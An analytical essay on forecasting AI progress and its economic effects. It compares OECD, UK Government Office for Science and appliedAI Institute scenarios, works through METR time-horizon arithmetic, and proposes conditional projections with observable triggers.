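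Only 31% of the firms using AI, or about a fifth of all firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. Only about one firm in ten in the bank's hiring study used AI intensively, so the 67% adoption figure greatly overstates how much work has changed. Using 67% in the formula for employment would treat a company with a few occasional users the same as one that had reorganised its accounts department.

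Revenue is a better measure of use because customers pay for what they use. AI revenue has exceeded the forecasts for both 2025 and 2026. The leading developers' annualised revenue more than tripled in about seven months, to $100 billion in July 2026, growing faster than in 2025. The growth may not last, and according to a Fortune headline in December, OpenAI's growth rate was reportedly stagnating. But by this measure adoption has been fast, though AI's effects on employment have been modest.

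The two can coexist because $100 billion is tiny compared with what employers spend on labour. American wages and salaries alone come to roughly $13 trillion a year, more than 100 times as much. But revenue doesn't measure how much labour AI replaces. The same $100 billion could correspond to $1 trillion of wages if AI did jobs for a tenth of a worker's pay, or to almost none if companies mostly bought it to do things they would never have hired anyone for.

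Employers have mixed expectations. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. In a euro area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and services firms that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth. Both groups could be right, because a firm that uses AI well can take customers from competitors and hire more people even as its industry employs fewer.

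## Government scenarios in place of a single trend line

A forecaster who extends one trend line has to pick a growth rate. Governments often avoid that choice by describing several futures and preparing for all of them. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four such futures for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In their working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, AI progress either stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and give none a probability. The OECD presents the paper as a baseline for analysing future developments.

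### How the OECD built four futures

The team reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and mapped what drives AI progress, using trend extrapolation as a supplement. It rated AI in each scenario on nine scales, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. AI in late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. If progress stalls, the scores stay there until 2030. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on every scale except the two for physical skills.

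In the stalled scenario, bigger models and reasoning training stop producing gains, and nobody invents a successor to the transformer. Airliner speeds levelled off in a similar way, at about 500 knots around 1960. In the slow scenario, gains shrink and investors lose interest. In the scenario where progress continues, developers can keep adding compute and data at current rates until 2030, or better algorithms make up for a shortfall. In the accelerating scenario, AI also does more of the research.

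Hobbs and colleagues tie these futures only loosely to their drivers, though. They allow for a stall caused by a collapse in investment, but also for one caused by technical limits while investment stays high. Heavy investment therefore doesn't rule out any of the four. Because each future is an outcome with a list of possible causes, it is less useful than a projection that depends on a named driver.

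The extrapolations are more specific. For software tasks, they start from METR's original 137-minute time horizon for GPT-5 and a doubling time of seven months. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the time needed for n doublings is

months = 7 · (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

or simply 7n when r is 1. The last column of the table applies these rules to a 16-hour horizon.

| Future | Rule for doublings | Horizon in mid-2030 | Time from GPT-5 to 16 hours |
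|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more, then none | 4 hours | Never |
| Slows | Each takes 30% longer | 2 days | 25 months |
| Continues | One every seven months | 24 days | 20 months |
| Accelerates | Each takes 10% less time | Over a month | 18 months |

The days in the table are 24 hours long, so a horizon of 24 days is 576 hours of work, three times what a reader thinking of eight-hour days would assume. Similarly, the team counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, whereas METR's working month is 167 hours.

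The accelerating curve also depends heavily on r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. With r at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings take only 70 months and the formula gives an infinite horizon in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at a horizon of one month, where they think the measure breaks down, and they call the 10% reduction "relatively arbitrary". Their accelerated scenario arrives in 2034 if the reduction is 3%, and in 2027 if it is 30%.

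They call all four futures plausible because they don't think the evidence can exclude any of them. Most of the experts' expectations for 2030 fell between progress slowing and progress continuing, but were held with little confidence. Some experts thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

The evidence was from October 2025 or earlier, and parts of it were soon out of date. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of 2025, was already above the stalled future's ceiling for 2030. Nine months after GPT-5 came out, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, which is sooner than any of the four rules would reach that level. That estimate is noisy, and METR had changed its tasks in between. But even starting from METR's revised figure of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, the accelerating rule would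 take 14 months to reach 16 hours.

Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. AI could still stall this way, but it would be at a much higher level than they describe. In their stall scenario, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics, but in 2026 AI proved conjectures that had been open for decades. One of their arguments against acceleration was a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, but METR's findings at Anthropic now suggest the opposite.

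### Futures without British policy

The UK's Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios for 2030. It wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office began with five uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13.

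The Government Office for Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June. It treats job losses as a separate uncertainty and adds a more hopeful scenario.

| 2026 scenario | AI in 2030 | Closest earlier scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks; limited disruption | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | Similar ability; open models nearly match closed ones | AI Wild West |
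| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks; mainly helps workers | None |
| Transformation Economy | Similar ability; replaces many workers | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

Both versions leave out anything the UK government might do, an approach the office called "policy off" in 2025. By contrast, the International Energy Agency's Stated Policies Scenario includes measures that governments have adopted or proposed. Leaving policy out makes sense because officials who used a scenario to test a retraining programme would count the benefits twice if the scenario already included that programme.

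But the choice makes the trends look harder to change than they are. British policy changes nothing in any of the five futures, so a reader could easily conclude that no British policy would make a difference. In 2025 the office tried to prevent that conclusion by calling it implausible that the UK would do nothing before 2030, but it also warned against overstating any one government's influence.

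Both points are right, but for different trends. The UK can do little about the growth of training compute, which depends mostly on American companies. It can do much more about planning permission for data centres, the use of AI in hospitals, and support for people who lose their jobs. Leaving out policy therefore distorts forecasts of these domestic effects most.

The first version also deliberately excluded largely favourable futures. This suggests that things will go badly unless the government acts, but doesn't show that acting would help. Augmented Growth partly corrects this, because accidents lead governments to agree on safety standards and AI becomes safer. But the agreement includes the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the office didn't exclude British policy completely. It could avoid the confusion by publishing some scenarios twice, with and without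 a specific British policy.

The office doesn't estimate likelihoods, but its choice of scenarios implies some. Even its lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than that of 2026, and progress in its two slow scenarios slows only after 2028, so none of its scenarios matches the OECD's stall scenario. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was one of the office's outside advisers, so the two reports aren't independent.

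According to the Government Office for Science, AI's time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It therefore doubled about every three months, yet the report's evidence section gives a doubling time of seven months. In the slowest scenarios, AI struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, but the proofs of autumn 2026 have already contradicted this, at least in mathematics. Those scenarios also assume that people will remain better at open-ended judgement. That assumption looks safer, since METR found in its November tests that models were weak at it.

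The range may be too narrow at the fast end as well. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts from 2029, but the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Ranges and probabilities

*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), from the German nonprofit appliedAI Institute, does give probabilities. As of August 2026, it put the chance that AI progress would plateau over the next 36 months at 5%, that it would continue at its recent pace at 50%, and that it would accelerate at 45%. The institute treats these as the only possibilities.

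Probabilities help people decide what to pay for. The institute lists 33 measures and considers 20 of them worthwhile in any future. Another eight make sense unless AI plateaus, and five only if it accelerates, including contingency plans for sudden job losses. Suppose such a plan costs €10 million and would save €100 million if progress accelerated. The expected saving is €45 million if the chance of acceleration is 45%, but only €5 million, half the plan's cost, if the chance is 5%. A minister who knows only that acceleration is plausible can't tell whether the plan is worth its cost.

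People who receive scenarios without probabilities tend to assign their own. When the UK's health department adapted the office's scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and used only the three scenarios that include it. For planning purposes, that is the same as giving a slowdown a probability of zero, but the department never had to state or defend that number.

Nobody knows enough about AI to distinguish a 45% chance of acceleration from a 35% one. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, for example, moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement, particularly once people quote it without the reasoning. The minister doesn't need a precise figure, because the contingency plan is worth funding at any probability above 10%. A rough range, such as 30% to 60%, would be just as useful and would better reflect the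 uncertainty.

Probabilities can also be scored. The institute gave a plateau in AI a 5% chance, so the squared error of its forecast will be 0.90 if AI plateaus and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The OECD's four scenarios can't be proved wrong as a set, because they cover everything from a halt to superintelligence. For computer use in 2030, they range from three-minute tasks to tasks of more than a month. Only the numbers that Hobbs and colleagues attached to each scenario made it possible to prove one wrong, and events overtook the stalled scenario within months.

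The institute's other two probabilities will be hard to score in 2029, because it sets no numerical boundary between continuing and accelerating progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which could count as acceleration or as a continuation of the faster trend since 2024.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Forecasts can change the thing they forecast, an effect known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues discuss it in their 2026 review of forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Extrapolation is especially exposed to it because it assumes that investment and regulation will continue as before, but investors and regulators read the forecasts and may respond to them. A chart of steady growth helps developers raise money for the chips that keep the growth going, but METR's chart also helped prompt calls to slow AI down.

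Government scenarios are supposed to have this effect. If ministers read Transformation Economy and keep unemployment low by helping people retrain, the scenario will have served its purpose, although its description of 2030 will be wrong. An ordinary score would count that error against it.

The RAND review recommends conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if a given policy or driver stays in place. If the policy changes, the forecast no longer needs to be scored. A forecaster can therefore avoid being tested by choosing a condition that is unlikely to hold. Asking for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, solves this because one of the conditions will be met. The difference between the two forecasts also estimates the policy's effect.

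The review also recommends choosing observable triggers in advance, so that planners know when to reconsider. Its own triggers are AI completing software projects of several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are sensible thresholds, but they are hard to observe. METR's old tasks are too short to test the first, and there is no agreed measure of the second, so officials could argue for months about whether either had been reached.

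### A projection with a trigger

The OECD's continuing future can be rewritten as a conditional projection. The thresholds below are illustrative.

> If the leading developers' compute for research and training grows at least threefold a year, and no pause in frontier training lasts more than three months, AI will complete 20-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2027. If compute growth stays below 1.7-fold a year for two consecutive half-years, planners should lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14. If AI reaches that level before July 2027, they should shorten it.

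METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026. At the OECD's rate, the horizon would double 2.7 times in the 19 months from the end of May 2026 to the end of 2027, reaching about 20 hours. At the slower rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would reach only about 8 hours, a difference large enough for a decent test to detect. The threshold of 1.7 is the square root of three, so it halves compute growth on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that also halves the growth of the horizon. Their model leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so the 14-month doubling time may be too long.

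The pauses of 2026 were too short to invalidate the projection, but a longer one would, and planners would then need a new forecast. If compute growth stays above threefold and the horizon is still 8 hours at the end of 2027, the projection was wrong. The condition for faster progress may well be met first. If METR's recent doubling time of 131 days also holds for 80% horizons, AI will reach an 80% horizon of 20 hours in spring 2027.

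Testing this requires software tasks much longer than 20 hours. If METR changes the tasks again, it will have to measure Mythos Preview on the new ones too, or the starting point won't be comparable. Governments would also need compute figures that most developers keep private. The appliedAI Institute lists mandatory monitoring and reporting among the measures worth taking whatever happens. Without it, compute growth could stay below the threshold for a year before anyone outside the companies noticed.
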